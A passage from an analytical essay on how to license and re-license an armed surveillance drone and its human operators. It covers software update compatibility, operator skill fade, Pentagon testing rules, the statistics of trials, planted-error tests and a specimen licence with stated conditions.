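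Drone operators might take longer to recover than the workers, who saw the result of every decision immediately. An operator may never find out whether a burning vehicle was a launcher. But a real detector's mistakes rarely follow a pattern as simple as "blue squares", so operators may have less useful knowledge to lose.

The researchers also simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. They trained each model on 200 examples and then trained a replacement on 5,000. All the replacements performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The replacement that scored 0.40 was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. A mature detector would probably change less than a model that had started with 200 examples, but this should be measured before anyone relies on it.

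Developers can train for compatibility directly. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the penalty that a model receives for its errors during training:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary penalty, $D$ is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets the extra weight given to those cases. With $\lambda_c = 2$, an error on one of those cases is penalised three times as heavily as an equally bad error elsewhere. In the simulations, some extra compatibility hardly reduced accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced it more.

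*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended this method by fitting each update to an individual user. The best methods improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by more than 10% on average, but others made it worse. Results also varied widely between users. These "users" were groups in a data set, such as husbands and wives, so the results do not show that real people work better with personalised updates. For an army, personalisation would mean licensing a separate version of the drone's software for each operator.

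A simpler remedy is to tell operators what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this always works, because updates may come too often to retrain operators each time, and it may be impossible to summarise a model's changes in terms a person can use. A warning such as "Be careful with vehicles in the open on sunny days" would help, but developers can give it only if they have found the pattern themselves.

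### When the people change

The evidence about a team can also go out of date while the software stays the same. An operator who spends a winter approving the drone's labels may forget how to recognise a launcher without them. To limit this kind of skill fade in civil aviation, the United States bars pilots from carrying passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A drone licence could require a number of unaided identifications each quarter, with the interval based on tests of how fast operators forget.

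Crews also turn over. If a third of a unit's operators leave each year, only 44% of those who took part in the licensing trials will remain after two years. Their replacements may have passed the same course without learning where the machine tends to fail. But they also have no old habits to overcome, so in the example with the trees, someone who had trained only on the new version might check exactly the right 10 vehicles. The same update could improve newcomers' performance and worsen that of veterans, and an average over the whole unit would hide both effects.

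An operator's growing trust in the machine is harder to see, since neither the software log nor the duty roster records it. In the earlier forest-road calculation, the operator's check reduced the machine's 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations to 39. If the operator grows more trusting over six quiet months and corrects 40% of the machine's errors instead of 60%, the team makes 49 errors, only one fewer than the machine would make alone.

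Crews may also improvise new uses for a machine. A crew with a drone for finding launchers may start using it to look for snipers on rooftops, although all its test flights were along roads. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that depends on GPS and ends up in a war where the enemy jams it. The guidebook also warns against the opposite mistake, in which slow or outdated testing keeps crews from using a system in a new way that would have worked.

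### What counts as a material change

Retesting everything after every change would be impractical, so a licence needs to define a "material" change. A useful definition can start from the dependability case and count a change as material if the old evidence no longer supports one of the licence's claims. The size of the change is a poor guide, because a one-line correction that confuses metres with feet could invalidate every claim about distance.

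New weights, the learned numbers inside the drone's detector, can change how it responds to any picture, even though the aircraft and its controls stay the same. A licensing body should therefore treat them as a material change until tests show otherwise. The first test is easy to run, since developers can replay old pictures and calculate the compatibility score.

Even a sharper camera affects claims about a drone's detection, supervision and collision avoidance, and each claim needs at least a brief check. The detector learned from the old camera's pictures, the operator has to get used to a different image, and the extra weight may lengthen the stopping distance.

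If the enemy starts building plywood decoy launchers, an error rate measured in trials without decoys no longer describes the performance of the drone and its crew, even though neither has changed. This is a material change, but no developer will report it in a change request, so the licensing body needs another way to find out, such as routine inspection of strike results.

The licence can cover more operator turnover if the original trials included a broader sample of operators. Replacing one operator with another from the same course is not a material change if the trials included many graduates of that course, but it is if they used only test pilots or the developers' own staff.

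### Three existing rules for changes

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has the broadest requirement for retesting. It calls for tests of critical safety features after any change made after a weapon's initial operational test, and says testers should use automated tools, such as simulations, whenever feasible.

They must also look for new "operating states". The armed drone's states might include searching, counting down, attacking and returning. If an update added a state, such as circling after losing its link, that state would get its own tests. If the update let the drone go straight from circling to a countdown, the whole weapon might need another operational test. Both steps depend on instructions from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth ordered cut by about half in 2025.

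This scheme suits conventional software better than learned models. Retraining a detector adds no states or paths between them, but the drone may then attack different vehicles. The general duty to test changes still applies, but it concerns safety features. In the example with the trees, the cancel button, the search boundary and the countdown would still work, so the update might pass even though the team had become worse.

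The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026, which covers defences against drones rather than drones that attack launchers, starts from the opposite presumption. According to an official release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a counter-drone weapon that has passed its safety review does not need another one for the same set-up and purpose "unless a material change creates a new risk". The release does not define a material change. Any workable licence would reuse sound evidence, but nobody can know whether retraining has created a new risk without testing for one. The rule should therefore require at least a short test before officials decide to skip a longer one.

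Officials also have a reason to decide that a change is immaterial. The release tells them to treat delay as an operational risk and to document every denial. If they have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". That risk is real when unknown drones are flying over a base. But the release describes no similar record for approvals that turn out badly, so officials will probably refuse too rarely, because they have to justify only their refusals.

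US medical-device law offers a third approach. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve certain changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, their risks, and how it will develop and test them. If a later change stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The changes generally must keep the device within its intended use.

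| Change | Directive 3000.09 | Counter-drone memorandum | Medical-device plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Tests of safety features; new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially | New safety review only if the change is material and creates a new risk | No new application if the plan covers the retraining and the new version passes |
| New sensor | Tests of safety features | Same as for new weights | May need a new application unless the plan covers the sensor |
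| New enemy tactic | Monitoring, and more tests if the environment has changed enough | Unclear, because the system, configuration and use case are the same | No equivalent |
| New crew | Periodic review of training | Not mentioned in the release | Staff turnover needs no application |

A plan of this kind would suit routine retraining of the drone's detector. It might allow the developers to add new pictures of the same launcher types, forbid them to add new types of target, and require a compatibility score of at least 0.99. To show that score with 95% confidence, the new version would have to get all of about 300 cases right, chosen at random from those the old version got right. The developers must not see those cases beforehand, or they could tune the software to pass.

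The medical comparison is limited because military systems, unlike scanners, face enemies who study their software in order to defeat it. The most urgent update may therefore be one that nobody thought to put in the plan. Pre-approving the predictable updates can still give testers more time for the others.

### Re-licensing, recall and reset

Tate and colleagues propose regression tests, which check whether a changed system can still do what it could do before. The tests could take place at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. Event-driven tests suit changes such as a software update or a new camera. Skill fade and growing trust happen gradually, so fixed intervals suit them better. The licensing body could then widen the licence, narrow it or leave it as it is.

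Monitoring can reveal problems between tests. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends logging data from systems in service, collecting user reports, and having "red teams" try to make the systems fail. It acknowledges that this takes staff and money and can disrupt operations. Tate and colleagues suggest that a run-time monitor could compare the machine's decisions with its normative oracles and trigger a recall if the two diverge more than before. Suppose the drones normally come too close to an obstacle on 2 flights in 100, but do so on 9 of 100 flights after an update. If the underlying rate had not changed, a result at least that bad would occur in only about one in 5,000 such samples, so grounding the drones would be reasonable.

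A change in how often operators override the machine is harder to interpret. If overrides fall by half after an update, the machine may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. Such a change should lead to a test of the operators rather than an automatic recall.

When a change goes wrong, Tate and colleagues would consider resetting the system to the version that first entered service. The reset restores the software, but it doesn't undo the operator's adaptation to the newer version. Suppose the operator in the example with the trees now checks only the 10 vehicles the new version gets wrong. If the army reinstalls the old version, 18 of its 20 mistakes will be on vehicles the operator no longer checks, so the team will make 18 errors, more than twice as many as when the update was new. A reset therefore needs its own briefing and regression test. It also brings back whatever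 weakness the update was meant to fix, which the enemy may already know about.

A recall requires the army to know which drones have which version. Records of how developers made each version would also help, and a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires some of these records. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must record the AI models, versions and significant data sets they use to generate or test software, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If a coding tool introduced the same fault into several programs, investigators could use these records to decide where else to look.

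### Run-time assurance and what it cannot check

Some monitors can also take control. In run-time assurance, a simple, thoroughly verified controller monitors a more complex one and takes over when the complex one approaches a limit. The Department of Defense guidebook describes this as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to steer the system into a safe condition.

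The drone's limit might be 10 metres from any power line. Suppose it is flying at 8 metres per second. It covers 4 metres in the half second the controller needs to react, and another 8 while braking. With 3 metres added for errors in the estimated position, the controller has to take over when the drone is 25 metres from the line. If a tailwind raises the speed to 13 metres per second and the drone brakes equally hard, that distance grows to about 41 metres. A full calculation would also include the drone's weight, battery charge, gusts and height. The guidebook calls defining such a boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge.

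The main benefit for licensing is that this controller does not depend on how the route planner works. Developers can replace the planner and still rely on the existing evidence that the drone will stop before a wire, provided that the sensors, the brakes and the connection between the two programs stay the same.

The takeover can itself be dangerous. The guidebook describes how experts analysed the safety of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks but before the test flights. They found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against exceeding the aircraft's flight limits, some ambiguous handoffs between person and machine, and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for returning control to a person.

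A run-time monitor also needs a standard that is much simpler than the decision it checks, such as distance from a wire. To check the label "this vehicle is a launcher", the monitor would need a second classifier, about as hard to verify as the first. Without one, it could still confirm that the drone is inside its search area, within its time limit and far enough from a listed hospital. But if the drone mistook a lorry carrying pipes along the permitted road for a launcher, it would pass all of these checks and the monitor would allow the attack.

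Finally, there may be no safe condition to steer the machine into. A drone with a fault can land on a test range, but landing in enemy territory hands it to the enemy. Breaking off an attack in the last second of a dive may only move the explosion somewhere else.

### Changing the software between flights: the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that DARPA and the US Air Force used to test AI pilots. In 2023 it flew the first close-range practice dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

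Developers can evidently change flight-critical software quickly without a full new approval process each time. But the flights were tests over a controlled range, with skilled test pilots ready to take over and no one trying to shoot the aircraft down. Those protections stayed in place while the software changed, and an unmanned drone over a forest road would lack most of them.

The flights are also weak evidence of the AI's reliability. Even 21 trouble-free flights with identical software would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software kept changing, so each version had far fewer flights. The X-62A is therefore a good model for developing an adaptive system quickly, but it does not show how to license one for people with less training and no second set of controls.

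### Repeated approval against a fast enemy

The Pentagon now wants systems that keep changing in service. Project Agincourt, the initiative meant to lead to the Autonomous Warfare Command, said in an October 2026 letter that its goal is "a system built to adapt at scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The letter promises that the department will use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Combat provides the most realistic evidence available, but only after the weapon has been used on real people, and the version tested may already be out of date.

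Whether a test is worth its delay depends on how long it takes and how often updates go wrong. Suppose a fleet of drones makes 100 recommendations a day, and new enemy camouflage raises their errors from 5 a day to 10. An update would bring errors back to 5 a day, so each day of waiting adds 5 errors. Suppose also that one update in ten is faulty and causes 20 extra errors a day for ten days before anyone notices. Installing updates without testing them then causes an average of 20 extra errors per update.

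Waiting three days for a test leads to 15 errors, which is worthwhile if the test catches every faulty update but not if it catches only half. Waiting thirty days for approval leads to 150 errors, which is not worthwhile even if the approval process catches every faulty update. This example uses invented numbers and counts all errors as equally bad. A longer test could be justified if faulty updates led mainly to attacks on civilians, while waiting led mainly to missed launchers.

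Shortening the tests is therefore better than choosing between slow approval and none. The same Pentagon software instruction connects operational evaluation to the automated process developers use to build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Such a process could replay thousands of old cases through a new detector in minutes. Trials with operators can't be automated this way, but a few crews could try each update for a day before everyone else receives it.

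The licence can also narrow while testing continues. If new camouflage has made the drone's labels unreliable, its commander could require approval for every attack, or restrict it to reconnaissance, until the update passes. Both options would let some launchers escape, but they would also reduce the harm done by waiting, giving the testers more time before delay becomes the larger risk.

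## The human-machine performance evidence a licensing body would need

A licensing body can sensibly renew or narrow a licence only if it had good evidence for granting it. For the armed drone, that evidence would come from trials of the drone and its operators working together, and later from their service records. The trial results below are invented, but testers could apply the same calculations to real results.

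### Joint results, and the same task done three ways

Suppose drone teams fly 200 trial missions along forest roads and hit the launcher in 170 of them. In the other 30, the launcher gets away 22 times, the drone crashes 5 times, and the team attacks an innocent vehicle 3 times. The licensing body should see these results separately for each condition. Wrongful attacks happened in 1.5% of all missions, but if all three happened in the 25 missions flown at dusk, the rate was 12% at dusk and zero in the 175 daylight missions. That might justify a licence for daylight but not for dusk.

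Testers can measure the operator's contribution, which mission results do not show, by having operators alone, the software alone, and the two together label the same vehicles. Suppose operators alone label 88% of 1,000 vehicles correctly, the software alone 95%, and the team 96.1%. The operator's check then appears to remove some errors. If the team scored only 93%, it would still outperform operators alone, but the army would get more accurate labels from the software alone.

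An operator who has already judged a vehicle may remember it, so no operator should see the same recording twice. Testers can split the recordings in half and give one group of operators the software's help only on the first half and another group only on the second. Measuring how the software performs alone takes almost no extra work, because the log already contains each recommendation it made before the operator responded.

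*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a test framework for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends starting from methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians already use for human teams. A basketball statistician, for example, can compare a team's scoring with a given player on the court and off it. Comparing the drone team with the software alone gives a similar measure of the operator's contribution.

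### Catches, wrongful overrides and time to intervene

The file also needs to show how often operators correct the software's errors and how often they override correct recommendations. In the earlier forest-road example, across 1,000 recommendations, operators corrected 30 of the software's 50 errors and wrongly overrode 19 correct recommendations, for a net gain of 11 correct decisions.

That gain could easily be luck. If the operators' 49 changes were as likely to do harm as good, a split at least as favourable as 30 to 19 would turn up about 8% of the time. So even a thousand recommendations are too few to show, by the usual 95% standard, that the check helps. The catch rate is also imprecise, since catching 30 errors out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 74%. With 240 catches out of 400, the range would shrink to about 55–65%. A fairly accurate machine won't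 make 400 errors on its own in a reasonable time, so testers have to plant some.

Reaction times need similar care. Suppose testers plant 100 wrong attacks, each with a 20-second countdown. Operators cancel 70 in time, after 11 seconds on average. They press the button too late for 10 and never press it for the other 20. A report that averaged only the successful cancellations would give a reaction time of 11 seconds and hide the 30 attacks that went ahead. The clock should start when the countdown appears and stop when the drone breaks off, and an operator who never responds should count as a failure rather than as missing data.

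### Workload, situation awareness and trust

These measures help to explain a team's results and can warn of problems before anyone makes a serious mistake.

Workload is how much of an operator's capacity the job takes up. Operators can rate it on a common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which covers things such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Testers can also add a small second task, such as answering radio calls, and measure how well the operator keeps up. When a second drone launches, an operator's ratings may hardly change even though the share of missed calls rises from 2% to 15%. Heart rate and breathing, which researchers used in the OFFSET exercise, provide a third measure.

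DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But its list of evidence on human-machine integration defines workload as how much work the system can handle. A tester who followed only that list could measure the system's capacity without measuring the operator's.

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems divides situation awareness into three parts: perceiving the situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can freeze the mission without warning, blank the screens and ask a question about each part, such as which road the drone is over, why it turned round, and whether it is about to start a countdown. They then compare the answers with the log. Testers can't freeze a drone in flight, so in live trials they would have to ask over the radio, which interrupts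 the operator and may draw their attention to something they had missed.

Testers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but the licence needs to be based on what operators do. Suppose one operator rates their trust in the drone at 6 out of 7, accepts 98% of its correct recommendations and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Another rates their trust at 3 out of 7, accepts 97% of the correct recommendations and rejects 15% of the wrong ones. Judged by the questionnaire, the second operator would seem more careful. People may not know how much they rely on a machine, or may give the answer they think a tester wants. The guidebook also calls for more than surveys of users' opinions.

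Trust ratings still belong in the file. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a research consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, points out that commanders who remain responsible for a machine will avoid using it unless they trust it. A low rating can therefore predict that a good drone will go unused. A high rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because users can be confident in a system that doesn't deserve it. One item in Manual 5000.101, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", therefore asks for too little.

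### Crews and records from service

A course certificate shows only that an operator once passed, so the licensing body also needs to know how long the skill lasts. Testers can measure this by retesting graduates after different periods without practice. Suppose operators catch 60% of planted errors just after training, 57% after 30 days, 52% after 60 and 41% after 90. If the break-even catch rate is 38%, as in the forest-road example, a 60-day limit between practice sessions leaves a margin of 14 percentage points, while a 90-day limit leaves only 3.

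The crew's records should include each operator's latest score, the date of their last session, and the software version they practised on. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive, since a confusing handbook can lower every operator's score.

After approval, most of the evidence will come from service. Porter and colleagues recommend building recording equipment into autonomous systems to capture data about their decisions, so that testers can learn from exercises and real operations. For the drone, the recording should include what the operator saw. A reviewer who has only the flight log may think the operator carelessly missed a warning that never appeared on the screen.

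Finding out whether the machine or the operator was right is harder. If the team wrongly attacks a lorry, the wreck may eventually reveal the mistake, but if it mistakes a launcher for a lorry, the launcher drives away and the mistake may go unnoticed. One solution is for independent analysts to check a random sample of past recommendations against other evidence, such as satellite pictures and later reports from the ground. They should not know what the machine or the operator decided, because knowing could influence their judgement. If they check 300 out of 10,000 recommendations and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. They will be unable to settle some cases and should report how many, because the drone may well have had trouble with the same ones.

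### Making trials resemble service

If testers ask units for volunteers, commanders will probably send their best operators. It is better to draw names by lot from everyone qualified, including recent graduates and people who barely passed.

Most trials take place during the working day, so they can easily miss the effects of fatigue. An operator in the ninth hour of a night shift may catch far fewer errors than the same operator at ten in the morning, so some trials should take place at the end of real shifts. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense asks testers to account for operators' stress, workload and fatigue. It also observes that tests of machines with an operator in or on the loop often need simulated or controlled conditions, while machines without one may need more realistic tests. That distinction seems questionable for the armed drone, because testing how a tired or deceived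 operator performs requires at least as much realism as testing the software.

Testing resistance to deception calls for a separate red team that tries to fool both the operator and the software, with plywood launchers or pipes arranged to look like rocket tubes. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. If the red team needs four days to build a decoy that works against each new version and the developers need thirty to counter it, a good score on the first day is weak evidence of how well the system will resist deception later.

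Testers should also delay the video, drop parts of it and cut the radio link at random moments. Testing rested and tired operators over good and bad links, with and without decoys, gives eight combinations. With 60 trials of each, there are 480 trials, and all of them help to show the effect of fatigue because operators are tired in half of them. The guidebook recommends this approach, which statisticians call design of experiments, for getting more information out of fewer tests. It does not make rare failures easier to find within one combination, since a claim about tired operators facing decoys over a bad link still depends on only 60 trials.

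### Planting errors without putting operators on guard

Planted errors should resemble the machine's own. Swapping labels at random will produce some errors that anyone would notice, such as a tractor labeled as a launcher. Testers can instead use recordings on which the real detector fails, including ones where it was very confident.

Testers can plant errors in the machine's recommendations to measure how often operators catch them, but it is hard to choose how often to do so. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 20 per shift, testers would need about 2,500 shifts to observe 50 natural errors. Planting an error in every tenth recommendation would provide 50 in 25 shifts. But two errors per shift would put operators on guard, and the trial would overstate the catch rate.

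One way around this is to use many operators and show each of them very few errors. For example, 100 operators could each work ten ordinary shifts and encounter one planted error at some point in the last five. Errors would then make up 0.5% of recommendations, which is still five times the natural rate but rare enough that most operators would not be expecting one. The trial would take 1,000 shifts, and each operator could take part only once, because colleagues talk and would expect a planted error in a second trial. Testers would also have to conceal the purpose of the trial until it was over.

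Airport software tests screeners by inserting pictures of guns and knives into the X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards that the threat was not real. An army could similarly plant wrong recommendations during training and routine surveillance flights. If 200 operators each encountered one planted error a month, the army would collect 2,400 results a year. However, an operator might dismiss a real warning as another test. On an armed flight, a planted recommendation could also lead to an actual attack, so this method should be used only when the weapon is physically unable to fire.

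Testers could also plant errors at several rates and extrapolate to lower ones. Suppose operators catch 75% of errors when 8% of recommendations are wrong, 68% at 4%, 61% at 2% and 54% at 1%. Each halving of the error rate lowers the catch rate by seven points. If the pattern continued, operators would catch only about 31% of errors at a rate of 0.1%. This method requires little testing, but it assumes the pattern holds at error rates nobody has tested.

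Finally, testers can observe whether operators check recommendations at all. The log could show that an operator opened the second picture for 90% of recommendations in the first month and for 35% in the sixth. Testers can collect this data for every recommendation, planted or not. It cannot replace the catch rate, because an operator can look at a picture and still miss what is wrong with it. However, an operator who approves an attack half a second after the recommendation appears cannot have examined it.

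For the drone, the best combination is probably a trial with many operators before approval, to measure a catch rate for the licence, and occasional planted errors in training afterwards, to check whether that rate is falling.

### How many trials are enough

Some claims in the file concern failures that should hardly ever happen, such as the team letting the drone hit a power line. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials that

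$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299. In general, $n$ trials without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$ at the same confidence level.

If a licensing body requires no failures in 59 trials, a good team with a true failure rate of 1% still has about a 45% chance of being refused. Testers can support the same claim with 181 trials and at most four failures, a test that team would pass about 96% of the time. They have to set the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand so that they can't keep testing until the results happen to look good.

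These figures assume that the trials are independent, and trials with the same operator are not. A person who is slow to notice one power line will probably be slow to notice the next. If each operator does $m$ trials and the results within an operator correlate at $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten operators who each do 30 trials provide 300 results, but with a correlation of 0.1 these count as 300 divided by 3.9, or about 77. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then near 4%, instead of 1%.

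| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth about | Failure rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 9 | 540 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 3.2% |

Testing more operators is usually more useful than running more trials with the same ten, because the extra trials soon stop helping. At this correlation, the ten operators' results can never count as more than 100 independent trials, so the bound stays at about 3% even if they repeat the task for a year.

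The correlation is uncertain. A trial with no failures contains no information about whether failures cluster in certain operators, so testers must estimate the correlation from other data, such as response times or earlier trials with failures. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the 300 results from ten operators would count as only about 31, and the bound would be about 9%. The formula is also only an approximation for rare events.

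Trial results can cluster by decoy as well as by operator. If 60 operators look at the same plywood launcher, the trial provides a lot of evidence about operators but hardly any about decoys, so a claim about decoys requires testing many different ones.

The Department of Defense's guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which can combine new results with earlier knowledge. Suppose an older version of the drone's software had 200 independent trials without a failure, and experts agree to count them as 50. Combined with 59 clean trials of the new version, these give an upper bound of about 2.7% on the failure rate, compared with 5% from the new trials alone. The discount is a judgement, and if the update introduced a new fault, including the older successes would make it harder to detect. The licensing body should therefore see the result both with and without the older trials.

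### Simulation as evidence

Simulators make many of these trials affordable. Sixty operators can face the same gust of wind at the same point in a trial, and testers can plant wrongful attacks without endangering anyone. But a simulated road may be tidier than a real one, and operators who know that nobody can die may approve attacks more readily.

The Department of Defense's guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing. It recommends running the machine's actual software in the simulator, and using government-owned simulators so that the developers' goals do not influence the results. It also advises testers to check whether simulated results match live ones in variability as well as average.

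The time an operator takes to cancel an attack shows the reason for that advice. Suppose the average is 9 seconds both in the simulator and in the field, so a comparison of averages finds no difference, but the standard deviation is 2 seconds in the simulator and 5 seconds in the field. If a cancellation has to arrive within 15 seconds and the times follow a bell curve, about 1 in 700 will be late in the simulator and about 1 in 9 in the field.

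Under Manual 5000.101, testers who combine live equipment with simulation must focus on checking how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and its environment. Licensing a team also requires checking whether people behave the same way in simulation as in live trials. Some of the operators should repeat similar missions in both settings, and testers should compare their catch rates, wrongful overrides, response times and how often they open the second picture. A few dozen live missions cannot confirm a failure rate below 1%, but they can reveal that operators are twice as careful in one setting as in the other.

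The simulator also needs scenarios that the developers have not seen. The manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from developers. The test set should include inputs unlike those in training.

### What the test guidance asks for

The Pentagon has worked on these problems for over a decade. According to the Department of War web page *Autonomous Systems*, officials held workshops on testing autonomy in 2015, 2019 and 2022 and planned to publish the guidebook in 2024. The guidebook came out in September 2025.

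The Department of Defense asks for testable requirements on who has authority and how handoffs work, along with measures of situation awareness, communication and collaboration. It suggests measures such as accuracy, response time and how well the result meets the commander's intent. The tests should also fit the operator's role. If an operator approves each action, testers should focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. If the operator only monitors, testers should check whether the system raises an alert when something goes wrong and whether people respond effectively.

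The guidebook describes measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It reports that current metrics rely on single-use test cases that do not treat people and machines as partners, and that the tools for setting human performance standards are still in development. Its methods also assume that people respond fairly predictably, which may be untrue under stress. A licensing body could therefore take a list of topics from the guidebook, but would have to justify its own passing scores.

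The guidebook's closest equivalent to a licence is task-based certification. Testers would certify a machine for particular tasks, widen the certification as the machine improves, and withhold it for tasks where nobody has shown that the machine is trustworthy. The guidebook compares this with how people gain qualifications, but notes that scoring complex decisions can be subjective.

Porter and colleagues' 2020 framework is more of an argument about how testing should change. They want testers to have rights to the software's decision processes and data, because contractors' trade-secret claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque. They also point out that not every human-machine pairing is a team, so tests designed for teams suit only some systems. Their framework is advice from a research centre and does not bind any programme.

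Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to collect evidence on whether users can predict and interpret the machine's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Testers must also collect evidence on whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. For the armed drone, these duties would support planting errors and measuring how long users take to intervene. The manual leaves test agencies to decide how much testing is adequate, and it does not yet apply to generative AI.

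The Pentagon's AI office has an advisory role under the manual. Its head issues guidance and best practices for testing AI and works with other offices on common tools. Its guidance on human-systems integration (fitting equipment, staffing and training to the equipment's users) can help a programme plan its trials, but the manual determines what operational testers must collect. Finding the systems to test has also been difficult. Porter and colleagues report that when the office's predecessor asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although its own count was several hundred.

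Experts outside the Pentagon have reached similar conclusions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human-systems integration for human-AI teams among the shortcomings in the Air Force's AI testing. CRUSER calls the safety assessment of autonomous systems an open basic-research problem and considers MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, insufficient for human-machine teams. A civilian standard may eventually help. The *Proposed Standard* from HFES, the professional society for human factors, describes a working group with military, aviation and transport experience that was still preparing an outline.

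### A specimen licence

Suppose the drone's trials are complete. A short licence might contain the following conditions, each with the finding that justifies it.

| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| The operator must approve every attack | Operators stopped 60 of 100 planted wrong attacks when they had to approve them, but only 41 of 100 under a countdown |
| One operator handles at most two drones | Operators stopped 58 of 100 wrong attacks with two drones and 39 of 100 with three |
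| Shifts last at most six hours | Operators caught 61% of planted errors in the first six hours and 44% after that |
| The thermal camera must be working | Teams rejected 51 of 60 different decoys with the camera and 14 of 60 without it |
| Forest roads in daylight only | Teams made no wrongful attacks in 175 daylight missions and three in 25 at dusk |
| The drone holds fire if the radio link fails | The drone never attacked in 299 tests that cut the link at random moments |
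| Operators practise with planted errors every 60 days | The catch rate fell to 52% after 60 days without practice and 41% after 90 |
| The licence expires after six months | No operator in the trials had used the drone for longer than that |

The daylight condition shows why the licence should state its calculations. If all 175 missions were independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks would be about 1.7%. But if 25 operators flew seven missions each, and each operator's results correlated at 0.1, the missions would count as only about 109 independent ones. The bound would then be 2.7%, which is the figure the licence should state.

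An application to fly over towns would fail on this evidence. Even if the developers had flown 40 independent missions over a mock town without a wrongful attack, the true rate of wrongful attacks could still be as high as 7% of missions.

The licensing body would also have to decide whether stopping 60 of 100 wrong attacks is good enough. The licence should state that number so that a commander who launches the drone knows the risk.

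### The objection that this takes too long

Collecting this evidence takes time, and soldiers may die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them. Adversaries may also field their systems after much lighter testing. This is a serious objection, particularly to trials that use hundreds of operators to measure one catch rate.

The trials themselves need not take long. If each of the 540 power-line trials in the table lasts half an hour, ten simulators can finish them in 27 hours. The trial in which 100 operators each work ten shifts takes ten working days if everyone works in parallel. Building a realistic simulator and releasing that many operators from their units would probably take much longer, but an army could start on both while the drone is still in development. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, finding problems early prevents expensive rework. That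 is plausible for the drone, since a confusing approval screen costs far less to change before the army has bought thousands of drones.

Porter and colleagues suggest a way to use the drone in the meantime. They compare difficult machines with medical residents, who learn all the skills of their profession but begin by practising the less risky ones under supervision. The army could first field the drone unarmed, for reconnaissance. On each flight, the software would record which vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts would later check whether it was right. Operators could review the same recommendations, though they might be less careful when no attack would follow. The armed version would then need fewer special trials.

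In an emergency, an army may not have time to complete 299 trials without a failure. The licensing body could accept 59 instead, provided the licence covers one operation, expires within weeks and states that a failure rate of almost 5% remains possible. The commander would at least know how much of the usual evidence was missing before deciding whether to launch.
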